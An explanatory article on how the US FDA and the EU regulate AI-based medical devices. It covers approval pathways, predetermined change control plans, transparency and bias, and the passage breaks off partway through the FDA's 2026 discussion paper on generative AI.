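# Vokinger and Gasser's "Regulating AI in medicine in the United States and Europe" (2021)

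## How medical AI software reached the market before 2021

"Regulating AI in medicine in the United States and Europe" is a two-page article by Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Gasser, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2021. It compares how the United States and the European Union, which were both still planning their rules, intended to regulate medical artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that looks for tumours on a scan or estimates the probability of a heart attack from an electrocardiogram. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, had published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in January 2021, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. In the meantime, AI software went to market under the ordinary rules for medical devices, which are needed to understand the plans.

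### When software counts as a medical device

In both the United States and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. US law treats software as a device when its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The EU definition, in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), explicitly includes software and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis to the medical purposes that count. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives, breaks the definition into steps in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The software must do more with data than store, send, search or losslessly compress it, must do so for the benefit of individual patients, and must have a medical purpose of its own. A smartwatch app that warns of an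 irregular heartbeat therefore qualifies, while a hospital's invoicing program and a register for epidemiologists do not. The risk of harm matters only later, when the manufacturer works out which class the device belongs to.

Medical AI software can also be divided into locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input until someone updates it, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour during use by learning from new data. Adaptive algorithms fit poorly with device review, which was designed for products that do not change, because their outputs may drift away from the ones the regulator examined. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, describes this problem and adds that outsiders could not tell how common it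 was, because the FDA's public summaries did not state whether an algorithm was locked or adaptive. For instance, Philips advertised its Illumeo image-management system as "adaptive", a term that may mean several things in marketing, and the FDA's summary did not specify which type of algorithm it used.

### The three FDA pathways

The FDA sorts devices into classes I, II and III by risk. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are very important for preventing serious impairment, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A new class III device will most likely need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest pathway. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. This generally requires at least one prospective trial, in which researchers enrol patients and then record what happens to them.

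Most other devices that need review go through the 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the new device's classification, the evidence needed to show equivalence, and its special controls. Special controls are requirements for a particular type of device, in addition to the general ones on registration, labelling and manufacturing. A 510(k) submission can include clinical data but does not have to, and the Cambridge chapter reports that most AI devices reached the market without new clinical testing.

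A device with no predicate would automatically be placed in class III, however harmless. The De Novo pathway exists to prevent this. A manufacturer can apply after the FDA has rejected its 510(k) for lack of equivalence, or directly if it sees no suitable predicate. It must show that general controls, with special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance that a low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective. There is no standard trial, so the clinical evidence varies with the product. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

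According to DiMe's *Comparison Chart for the U.S. Regulatory Pathways*, the FDA "clears" a 510(k) device, "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA. Much of the research literature uses "approved" for all three, which makes the typical AI product sound more thoroughly examined than it was.

### The European route

Europe had no equivalent of the FDA. EU law puts devices in class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest risk to highest. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares on its own responsibility that the product meets the legal requirements. From class IIa upwards, it must hire a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company, such as TÜV in Germany) that a member state has designated to assess whether devices meet those requirements. If the device passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it across the EU. At the time, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway,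 Switzerland and Turkey also recognised the mark under treaties.

The manufacturer could pick a notified body in any of these countries. It was unclear whether the notified bodies knew how to assess AI. Kayser-Bril reported in *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated* that the news and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch asked the German authority that oversees them. The authority called the question "not productive", saying the matter belonged at the European level.

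Until May 2021, Europe regulated most of this software under Directive 93/42/EEC, which each country had to turn into national law. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), delayed a year by the pandemic, then replaced the directive and applies directly in every member state. A separate regulation (IVDR) followed in May 2022 for in vitro diagnostic devices, which test specimens such as blood or tissue. It has its own four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Both regulations made certification requirements stricter, and neither has rules specific to AI. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* calls the old directive more permissive than the FDA and describes the MDR as a much stricter law, at least on paper.

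The important change for software was the MDR's Rule 11. As reprinted by Lexaris, the rule puts software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in class IIa by default. The software moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes also starts in IIa, and all other software is in class I. Software that only drives another device takes that device's class, as the Finnish regulator Fimea notes. A program that helps doctors diagnose or treat can therefore no longer be in class I, so its manufacturer can no longer certify it alone.

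### A bleeding detector under both systems

BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, searches head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. If it detects a possible bleed, it sends a notification with a small preview image to the radiologist's desktop, and the radiologist can open the full scan ahead of its turn. Unflagged scans keep their place in the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

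The FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase by 510(k) on August 1, 2018, as a class II device. The application summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *K180647 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd*, lists Viz.ai's ContaCT as the predicate. Unlike BriefCase, ContaCT looks for a blocked large blood vessel on a CT angiogram and alerts a neurovascular specialist by mobile phone. Aidoc argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness because both products use deep learning to flag urgent head scans and leave normal care undisturbed, and the FDA agreed. ContaCT had itself come through De Novo, so its De Novo grant opened the easier 510(k) pathway to a competitor.

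Aidoc submitted clinical data from a test of BriefCase on 198 past cases from three sites, two of them in the US. About half the cases had a bleed. The software flagged 93.6% of the bleeds (95% confidence interval 86.6% to 97.6%) and correctly left 92.3% of the other scans unflagged (85.4% to 96.6%). Both figures were above the 80% target, but a smaller share of alerts would be correct where bleeds are less common than in the test. If one scan in ten showed a bleed, the same accuracy would produce about 94 correct alerts and 69 false ones per 1,000 scans.

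Aidoc also found that, for 59 bleeds its software had caught, the notification came after 4.5 minutes on average, whereas radiologists following the normal queue had opened the scan after 72.6 minutes. The mean gap of 68 minutes partly reflects a few very long waits, since the median gap was 37 minutes. Treating the gap as time saved also assumes that radiologists respond to the notification at once. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

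Under the MDR, Aidoc would not need to find a predicate. BriefCase is a device because it analyses images of individual patients for a medical purpose. Aidoc's labelling describes it as an aid to triage and rules out diagnostic use. Even so, it appears to belong in at least class IIa under Rule 11, because deciding whose scan to read first is a step towards a diagnosis. The argument for IIa is that a missed flag leaves the patient where they would have been without the software. The argument for a higher class is that a bleed in the skull can require surgery or kill, and a radiologist who trusts the flags may be slower to reach unflagged scans. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the EU guidance bases the class on the patient's condition and how significant the information is for the decision. Here the condition is grave and the information moderately important,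 which suggests IIb, though a strict assessor could defend III. All three classes require a notified body. Aidoc did take the product to Europe, where the May 2022 version was CE marked, according to a model card hosted by the standards organisation HL7.

### How a cancer tool descends from heart software of 1998

BriefCase's predicate used AI for a similar job, but the link between a device and its predicate can be much looser, as it was for Arterys Oncology DL, which the FDA cleared in January 2018. The program helps clinicians find, outline and measure lesions in the lung and liver, using deep learning for part of the outlining. Its predicate was syngo TrueD, a viewer for comparing scans. The comparison table in Innolitics' *K173542 · Arterys, Inc* leaves syngo TrueD's entry for semi-automatic outlining blank. The only counterpart for that feature was in a "reference device", Arterys's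 own Cardio DL, which outlined the ventricles of the heart.

Arterys reported only non-clinical tests, and the public summary contains no accuracy figures for the deep learning models. The FDA cleared the software 70 days after receiving the application, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

The resemblance is even weaker further back. The Cambridge chapter, drawing on *Lifecycle Regulation of Artificial Intelligence– and Machine Learning–Based Software Devices in Medicine* (Hwang, Kesselheim and Vokinger, 2019), traces Arterys Oncology DL to cardiac imaging software that the FDA cleared in 1998 as equivalent to devices on sale before 1976. Each device may closely resemble the one before it, but small differences add up, and after enough links the last device can have almost nothing in common with the first. The evidence doesn't accumulate in the same way. *Identification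 of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so a device may inherit the faults of a poor predicate. It cites an estimate that 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that had been recalled. Critics disagree about whether the whole pathway is flawed or only its use for high-risk and complex technology.

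Arterys was not an isolated case. Vokinger's research group later examined AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021, in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). More than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI in it, and in radiology the AI's task often differed between a device and its predicate. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI component, but this is weak reassurance, because an algorithm that misses slightly more tumours than it should is hard to notice in ordinary use.

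### What was on the market by 2020

The main source on the market as a whole is Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger's *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA* (2021), which counts the machine learning devices that entered the US or European market between January 2015 and March 2020. It lists 222 in the US and 240 in Europe. Because 124 appear in both lists, there were 338 different devices. More than half of the devices in each market were for radiology. The number entering the market each year grew from 9 in 2015 to 77 in 2019 in the US, and from 13 to 100 in Europe.

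| Route to market | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US: 510(k) | 204 | 92% |
| US: De Novo | 15 | 7% |
| US: PMA | 3 | 1% |
| Europe: class I | 85 | 35% |
| Europe: class IIa | 95 | 40% |
| Europe: class IIb | 28 | 12% |
| Europe: class III | 2 | 1% |
| Europe: in vitro diagnostics | 11 | 5% |
| Europe: class unknown | 19 | 8% |

Only five of the 462 cases involved the strictest review: three PMA devices in the United States and two class III devices in Europe. De Novo also requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and notified bodies assess devices in classes IIa and IIb, so Kayser-Bril goes too far in concluding that manufacturers had to demonstrate both in only those five cases. For Europe, the 85 devices in class I matter more than the two in class III. They made up about a third of the European total, and manufacturers could put them on sale without any outside assessment.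 Rule 11 would move those that inform diagnosis or treatment into a higher class.

Devices were also sorted inconsistently. Two of the three PMA devices helped to detect breast cancer or breast abnormalities, but MammoScreen, which also supports breast cancer detection, reached the market through 510(k). In Europe, Muehlematter and colleagues found that a device's class was associated with the manufacturer's home country and size. They suspected that notified bodies applied different standards and that manufacturers could shop around among them.

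Of the 124 shared devices, 80 reached Europe first. Among those that went through 510(k) in the US, the CE mark came a median of 137 days earlier. Muehlematter and colleagues suggested that European review may have been less rigorous, and pointed to an FDA report on 12 devices that only Europe had approved and that later proved unsafe or ineffective. They rightly called this a hypothesis, because they had collected approval dates but not filing dates and so could not tell whether a company had applied in Europe first or had faced a slower review in the US. The FDA is also not a neutral source on this subject.

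The European total is less certain than the American one. For the US, the researchers read all 147 De Novo and 198 PMA entries in the FDA's public database and searched the 15,908 510(k) entries by keyword. Europe had no public register of CE-marked devices. The Commission's database, Eudamed, was open only to authorities, and the information manufacturers gave to notified bodies was confidential. The researchers therefore searched national databases in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the UK, each in its own language and covering a fraction of the market, and then news articles and company websites. Device databases supplied 91% of the American list but only 63% of the European one, and the true European number was probably higher.

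The American record was also incomplete, as the FDA's summaries often omitted whether a product used AI. The researchers missed SnoreSounds, a snoring analyser, in their FDA search because the agency's document described it only as "software"; they learned of its neural network from a press release. They had some hope that Europe's record would improve with a new version of Eudamed, due to be fully working in 2022, which would make certificates and summaries of safety and clinical performance public.

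## What the 2021 article compared, and how it was received

Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger qualified as both a lawyer and a physician, and holds chairs at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Urs Gasser, a legal scholar, hosted her as a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School in 2016 and 2017, according to the University of Zurich's profile of her.

Vokinger and Gasser's *Regulating AI in medicine in the United States and Europe* came out on 10 September 2021. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded part of Vokinger and Gasser's work. The account of the article's content below relies on a later paper that cites it, Wong, Ming and Raja Ali's *The Intersection of ChatGPT, Clinical Medicine, and Medical Education* (2023).

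Wong and colleagues cite the article as saying that individual federal agencies are responsible for AI in the United States, and that regulation covers the product's lifecycle, transparency to users and algorithmic bias. They make the second point in a paragraph about EU law, so it is unclear whether Vokinger and Gasser meant it for the EU alone or for the United States as well. American and European regulators had published plans on all three subjects by the time the article appeared.

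### The FDA's plans and the draft AI Act

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on modifications to AI software. Under the existing rules, a manufacturer that changed a device after launch might need another review, through a new 510(k) or a supplement to its PMA. An algorithm that keeps learning could require such reviews constantly. The FDA invited comments, held a public workshop in February 2020 and published an action plan in January 2021. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) give the fullest contemporary analysis in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*. They point out that the plan was neither complete nor in operation, since the FDA still had to write the guidance for manufacturers.

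The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, held its own consultation and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act would apply to every sector, banning some uses of AI and allowing high-risk ones, including medical AI, only under certain conditions. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, these conditions, in Articles 9 to 15 of the draft, cover risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The MDR would still apply, so the maker of an AI device would have to comply with both laws. The same notified bodies would oversee both, and a single CE mark would cover them.

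The FDA made plans for medical devices because those are its responsibility, and it left AI in other fields to other agencies. This division lets specialists write detailed rules, for instance on how to test a retrained algorithm. But it leaves gaps where no agency has authority, or where none chooses to use it, and Gilbert and colleagues note that the FDA did not regulate many medical AI tools. A cross-sector law closes such gaps more easily, but its wording must be general enough to fit both a credit score and a brain scan.

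### Lifecycle regulation

Lifecycle regulation means oversight that continues after a product enters the market and covers its later changes. Adaptive algorithms most obviously need it, but locked ones do too. Gilbert and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. When outside researchers tested it on other patients, it identified the onset of sepsis poorly. The model did not learn during use, so adaptation did not cause the failure. Routine monitoring of its results in hospitals could have revealed the problem earlier.

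The FDA's solution was the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a manufacturer would submit with the device. The plan had two parts. In the "SaMD pre-specifications" (SaMD stands for software as a medical device), the manufacturer would describe what it intended to change. In the "algorithm change protocol", it would explain, step by step, how it would make each change and check that the device remained safe and effective.

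Suppose a company sells software that marks possible nodules on lung scans. The company's pre-specifications might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals to make the software more accurate, while a radiologist continues to make the diagnosis. Its protocol would set out which scans to collect, who labels them, how to retrain the model, what score the new version must reach and what happens if it falls short. If the FDA accepted both parts, the company could release updates within those limits without a new review. Any other significant change would need the normal review. The company would also monitor how the software performed in practice and report to the FDA periodically.

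Gilbert and colleagues consider this a smaller departure from tradition than it appears. The regulator still decides which changes are acceptable, but does so before the device is sold instead of before each update. They expect the approach to protect patients if the FDA is sufficiently involved in checking the monitoring data. Otherwise, only the company would know whether its updates had worked.

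The Commission's draft contained the same basic idea. A "substantial modification" would require a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets the legal requirements. Changes to a learning system would not count as substantial if the provider had determined them in advance and the original assessment had covered them. Providers would also need a system for monitoring their products after sale. But the draft did not specify what a plan for future changes should contain.

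Lekadir, Quaglio and colleagues (2022) wrote for the European Parliament, in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, that the proposal lacked mechanisms to deal with continuous learning. The criticism is fair as far as procedure goes, because a manufacturer could read the clause on predetermined changes and still not know what to send to its notified body. It is too strong if it means that the Commission had overlooked continuous learning, since that clause addresses it.

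### Transparency and bias

Lekadir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Traceability means people can find out how developers built and tested a system and how it has performed since. Explainability means people can understand why the system produced a particular result. A radiologist might know which hospitals supplied the training scans but not why the software marked one shadow and ignored another.

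The FDA's plans dealt mainly with traceability. Manufacturers would label algorithm changes clearly so that users would know when a product had changed. This matters because doctors adjust to a tool's usual errors. A radiologist who knows that a program often mistakes blood vessels for nodules will discount such alerts, and may continue to do so after an update has fixed the fault. The Commission made transparency one of the legal requirements for high-risk systems. It also proposed an EU database of stand-alone high-risk AI, where complaints and incidents might be registered, but Gilbert and colleagues found the draft too vague to show how useful the database would be.

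Algorithmic bias means a system performs systematically worse for some groups of people. It often starts with the training data. If most of the photographs used to train a skin cancer detector show pale skin, the detector may miss cancers on dark skin even though its average accuracy is high. The data can also reflect unequal treatment. An algorithm that learns from past diagnoses will learn the mistakes doctors made with patients they took less seriously.

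The FDA planned to support methods for finding and removing bias and for testing whether algorithms still work under different conditions. The Commission relied on its data governance requirement, which concerns how developers choose and prepare their data. This requirement added to European device law because the MDR, as Lekadir and colleagues observe, did not cover identifying algorithmic bias. Neither side set a limit on how much a device's accuracy could differ between groups, so a company could measure a gap, disclose it and still not know whether it was acceptable.

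### Proposals in the Cambridge chapter

The Cambridge chapter *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, which draws on Vokinger's earlier work, makes more detailed proposals of its own, which the 2021 article may not share.

The chapter recommends clinical testing before a device reaches the market, in proportion to the device's risk. Ideally, devices that predict, diagnose or treat disease would go through prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients. The chapter argues that stricter testing could speed up the adoption of AI, because a few serious errors can turn people against a whole technology. It compares medical AI to self-driving cars, where one pedestrian's death caused great alarm even though the cars may be safer than human drivers on average. The comparison supports testing in general but does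 not show how much testing is worth the delay for a particular device.

After launch, regulators and manufacturers would agree on an industry-wide "safe harbor", a list of changes that need no prior review. It could include performance improvements as long as the intended use and the type of input data stayed the same. The manufacturer would have to record each change and agree that it posed no safety risk to patients. The list would not include a change from aiding a diagnosis to making a definitive one.

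The chapter also proposes regular audits, using data from actual use and outcome measures chosen at approval. Authorisation could expire automatically after a period such as five years, so that regulators would have to review the accumulated changes. Manufacturers would publish changes to their algorithms, inputs and performance, and report annually on the data they collect. The FDA would state in its public summaries whether a device contains AI and whether the algorithm is locked or adaptive. European authorities would start publishing such summaries too.

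### Can a safe harbor prevent gradual decline?

The audits and the expiry date address an objection raised in the chapter, that a series of permitted changes may add up to a device that behaves very differently from the one the regulator reviewed. Chains of 510(k) predicates pose a similar problem, but software updates can follow each other within weeks.

If a bleeding detector finds 94% of bleeds, the safe harbor permits any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. With monthly updates, the detector could lose six points in a year and 30 in five years, leaving it at 64%. This is the worst case, since companies generally try to improve their products. But a test on 1,000 bleeds would measure the detection rate only to within about 1.5 points either way, so each half-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

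The remedy is to compare every update with the version the regulator originally reviewed. The total permitted loss would then be half a point, however many updates the company released. The chapter does not specify a baseline for the safe harbor, but its audits would use measures fixed at approval and could serve this purpose if they were frequent enough. An expiry date after five years would come too late to stop the decline in the example, although it would eventually force the company to produce evidence.

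Audits also depend on knowing the right answers. These are fairly easy to get for a bleeding detector, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but much harder to get for software that predicts heart attacks. A heart attack may take years to occur, and a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents it, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. An audit of average accuracy could also miss a decline that affects only one group of patients.

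Another weakness is that the manufacturer would judge whether its own change was safe. The FDA's proposal is stronger here because agency staff would examine the limits and test procedure for each device, though this would be more work for the agency than a common list. A sensible combination would use the list for routine changes to low-risk devices and require individual plans for the rest, with the originally reviewed version as the baseline in both cases.

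### Was the American plan better?

Gilbert and colleagues published their comparison about six weeks after Vokinger and Gasser's. They called the FDA's approach "structured and comprehensive" and found that the EU's overlapped with it but lacked detail. They attributed the difference partly to the consultations. The FDA had asked for comments on a specific proposal about medical software, whereas the Commission had consulted on a broad white paper without draft rules and received little focused discussion of how to oversee medical devices that learn.

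The MDR had no rules specific to AI, so it did not fill the gap, and Gilbert and colleagues found no mention of machine learning in the related guidance either. COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, had concluded in 2020 that manufacturers could lawfully sell adaptive devices under the MDR, but it wanted practical guidance and a revised software standard that would require a change protocol. Gilbert and colleagues agreed that a new standard would help but doubted that it would be enough for notified bodies, which had to judge individual products. They warned that companies might avoid the European market and that oversight would be uneven.

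Vokinger and Gasser did not think the EU could simply copy the FDA. Europe had stricter data protection rules, which affect how a company can use patient data to update an algorithm. It also had less experience of monitoring devices in everyday use, and public attitudes to AI were different. They therefore asked the European Commission for a detailed plan and a consultation of its own.

The authors' affiliations include digital health companies such as Ada Health and Una Health, which stood to gain from easier updates. The verdict also compares different kinds of document. The FDA documents were non-binding plans from a specialist agency, while the Commission's was a draft law for the whole economy, and laws often leave technical detail to later guidance. *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* was less favourable to the FDA, finding that neither side had resolved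 all the issues, including oversight throughout the lifecycle.

Even so, Gilbert and colleagues were right about the lack of detail, and later evidence supports them. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026), Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues reviewed 70 studies published between 2018 and 2025 and found that companies were using FDA guidance to get through the European process.

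### Citations and influence

Wong and colleagues cite the 2021 article as background in a short passage on regulation, without testing or disputing its claims. Their paper is mostly about chatbots in medicine and medical education. Other academic papers probably cite the article too, but several of the works closest to its subject do not. Gilbert and colleagues cite two other papers by Vokinger but not this one, which probably came out after they had finished theirs. Semedo and colleagues' review covers 70 studies, including Gilbert and colleagues' paper and the count of approved devices by Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, but not the 2021 article.

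No official report is known to cite the article. Lekadir and colleagues' study for the European Parliament covers many of the same topics, but its bibliography has no entry under Vokinger's name. There is therefore no basis for saying that the article influenced policy. Vokinger may have had influence in other ways, since she advises authorities and international organisations, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile.

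### Vokinger's case for targeted rules

In 2024 Vokinger discussed the two approaches in an interview that Swissinfo published as *AI regulations must strike a balance between innovation and safety*. Switzerland was then deciding whether to regulate AI. She argued against a comprehensive law like the EU's and in favour of finding and filling the gaps in each sector's existing rules. In medicine, for example, legislators would need to decide which tasks doctors may delegate to machines.

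Vokinger praised the FDA for developing rules that cover a device's whole lifecycle and for involving scientists and others in the work. She found the situation in Europe less clear and less transparent, and described the AI Act as a strict set of general rules rather than specific ones for medical devices. The EU has specific device rules in the MDR, so her objection applies to the general law added on top of them. That law can mean more paperwork for manufacturers without making the requirements for their products clearer, but it can still help patients where the device rules leave gaps, as they did on bias.

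Targeted rules can still be strict. Vokinger noted that companies had tested many AI devices in only one country, often China or the United States, and that the results might not hold for Swiss patients. She suggested that Switzerland might have to set its own requirements before authorising such devices. She also said it could not ignore the AI Act, because EU countries surround it and medicine is an international field.

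## What the United States did after 2021

The FDA began accepting predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) before any statute mentioned them, as early as 2020 according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. Congress supplied the legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on drugs and devices. The section lets a manufacturer change a device without a new 510(k) or PMA supplement if the change follows a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

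### What a plan contains

The guidance keeps the two parts that the FDA proposed in 2019, under new names, and adds a third.

The description of modifications, formerly called the pre-specifications, must cover each change in enough detail for someone to test it. The manufacturer also says whether the change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

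The modification protocol was formerly called the algorithm change protocol. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. The manufacturer cannot release a version under the plan if it misses a pass mark.

The new part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers the changes' possible combined effects.

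The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. Afterwards, the manufacturer still has to check any change outside the plan against the ordinary rule, which requires a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new intended use needs a new submission, and a change to the plan itself usually does too.

Section 515C also limits predicate creep. A later applicant can claim equivalence only to the version of a device that the FDA reviewed, not to one the manufacturer has since updated under its plan.

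### Retraining a clot detector for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible blood clots on CT scans of the lungs. When the FDA cleared it, the software found 92% of clots on scans from two makers' machines. Hospitals then start buying a third maker's scanner, which produces slightly different images, and the software finds only 84% of clots on these. The company decides to retrain the software with scans from the new machine.

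Without a PCCP, the company needs a new 510(k), because retraining changes the part of the software that finds the clots. The company tests the new version, writes up a comparison with the old one and waits for a decision. Meanwhile, patients in the new scanner get the version that misses 16% of clots. When a fourth maker's scanner arrives, the company has to repeat the process.

With a PCCP, the original application would already have described retraining for other makers' CT scanners. The protocol might require 300 scans showing clots for each new type of scanner, taken at hospitals that supplied no training data, with three radiologists deciding where the clots are. To pass, a new version would have to find at least 90% of the clots on scans from the new scanner. On scans from the old scanners, the percentage it finds could be no more than one point below that of the originally cleared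 version.

The company's first attempt finds 93% on the new scanner but only 89% on the old machines, so it fails. The company adds more scans from the old machines to the training set and tries again. The second version finds 92% on both, so the company records the results, updates the labelling, tells its customers and releases it without asking the FDA.

An FDA reviewer might well have asked for more scans before accepting this protocol, because a test on 300 clots measures the detection rate only to within about three percentage points.

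If the company later wanted the software to find tumours too, it would need a new submission, however well the retrained version performed.

### Limits of the plans

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US health department that manufacturers still had only a "limited ability to update models or expand indications without new submissions". The limit on expanding indications, the conditions and patients a device is for, is largely deliberate. A plan covers changes the manufacturer can foresee and test for, and evidence that software finds clots is little evidence that it finds tumours.

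The plans also have not brought adaptive algorithms into use, although they were originally proposed for such algorithms. The Norwegian Directorate of Health reports that, as of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device that learns continuously. Until then, manufacturers were updating locked algorithms in steps, as in the clot example.

A plan also requires regulatory expertise and fresh test data, and large companies have more of both. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that lifecycle regulation raises barriers to entry and leads hospitals to favour vendors that are ready for it. This is plausible, but a small company without a plan would have to file a new 510(k) for each significant update, which is also expensive.

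### The January 2025 draft guidance

PCCPs deal only with changes. In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It covers what an application for an AI device should contain and how the manufacturer should manage the device once it is on sale. No final version is known as of December 2026.

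The draft covers all three subjects of the 2021 debate. On lifecycle, the FDA recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor a device's performance once it is in use. On transparency, it recommends labelling that explains how the device uses AI, and offers a sample "model card", a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. On bias, it asks for data that represent the intended patients and for separate results for relevant groups.

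The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, welcomed the advice on labelling and urged the FDA to finalise the draft, as RAPS reported. Another group complained that the FDA "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring" and had not clearly described mechanisms such as periodic reports or third-party audits.

The National Health Council, a coalition of patient organisations whose members also include drug and device businesses, wanted firmer rules as well. It asked the FDA to make independent validation and monitoring mandatory, with pre-approved benchmarks for every update. If a device worked substantially worse for one group of patients, the manufacturer would have to fix the problem before authorisation or, if it could not, disclose it on the label.

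### What binds a manufacturer

The complaint about monitoring applies to everything the FDA publishes as guidance, final or draft. Guidance describes what the agency thinks a good application looks like, but a manufacturer may meet the legal requirements in another way. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance can expect questions and delay, since it still has to persuade the FDA. This pressure mostly ends once the device is on the market, when monitoring starts.

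Manufacturers are legally bound by the statute, any special controls for their type of device and the terms of any authorised PCCP. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They must also follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which governs how they design products, handle complaints and correct faults.

AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' trade association, considers these rules sufficient. In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. AdvaMed, whose members would pay for the monitoring, replied that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. AdvaMed's argument that one method cannot suit every device is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the existing rules would catch a gradual decline in a device's performance. Injury reports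 and complaints depend on someone noticing that the software was wrong. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the quality regulation requires new verification after release when the manufacturer changes the design, but an AI model's performance can drift without any change to the model.

### How few summaries report race or ethnicity

The main evidence on demographic reporting is *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues. They reviewed the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents gave the race or ethnicity of study patients for only 3.6% of the devices. They gave no information on age for 81.6% and none on socioeconomic status for 99.1%. They included detailed results from performance studies for 46.1%.

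These figures measure public disclosure. A manufacturer may have tested its device on a diverse group of patients and reported this to the FDA in confidence. But a hospital choosing a device usually can't see the confidential file, and for most of these products it couldn't tell from the FDA's public documents whether the test patients resembled its own. A single percentage covering nearly three decades can also hide recent improvement, and the study predates the January 2025 draft, so it can't show whether the FDA's new recommendations have changed anything.

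### More than 1,500 devices, none of them generative

By May 2024 the FDA had authorised 882 devices with an AI component, 856 of them (97%) through the 510(k) pathway. The American Hospital Association counted just over 1,240 in its comments on the FDA's 2025 request, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. By September 2026 the total was more than 1,500, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The Bipartisan Policy Center's 2026 comments give no newer percentage for 510(k) but confirm that it still accounts for most AI devices.

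None of the 1,500 uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which composes text or images in response to almost any input. The FDA has given a few generative AI products breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up development and review. One is a tool from Aidoc, the maker of BriefCase, that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports. Other companies avoid FDA review by offering administrative or wellness functions. Dexcom, for example, added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users wellness advice, and said this needed no premarket submission.

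### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. Like the 2019 paper on adaptive algorithms, it is an early step. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether its ideas would require new legal powers. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale fit within existing processes, but those for monitoring after sale may need new authority.

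The central idea is to judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, and has four levels:

- **Non-directive:** it provides information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- **Action-directing:** it tells a patient or clinician to do something specific.
- **Action-taking under supervision:** it acts while a health professional oversees it.
- **Fully autonomous:** it acts alone.

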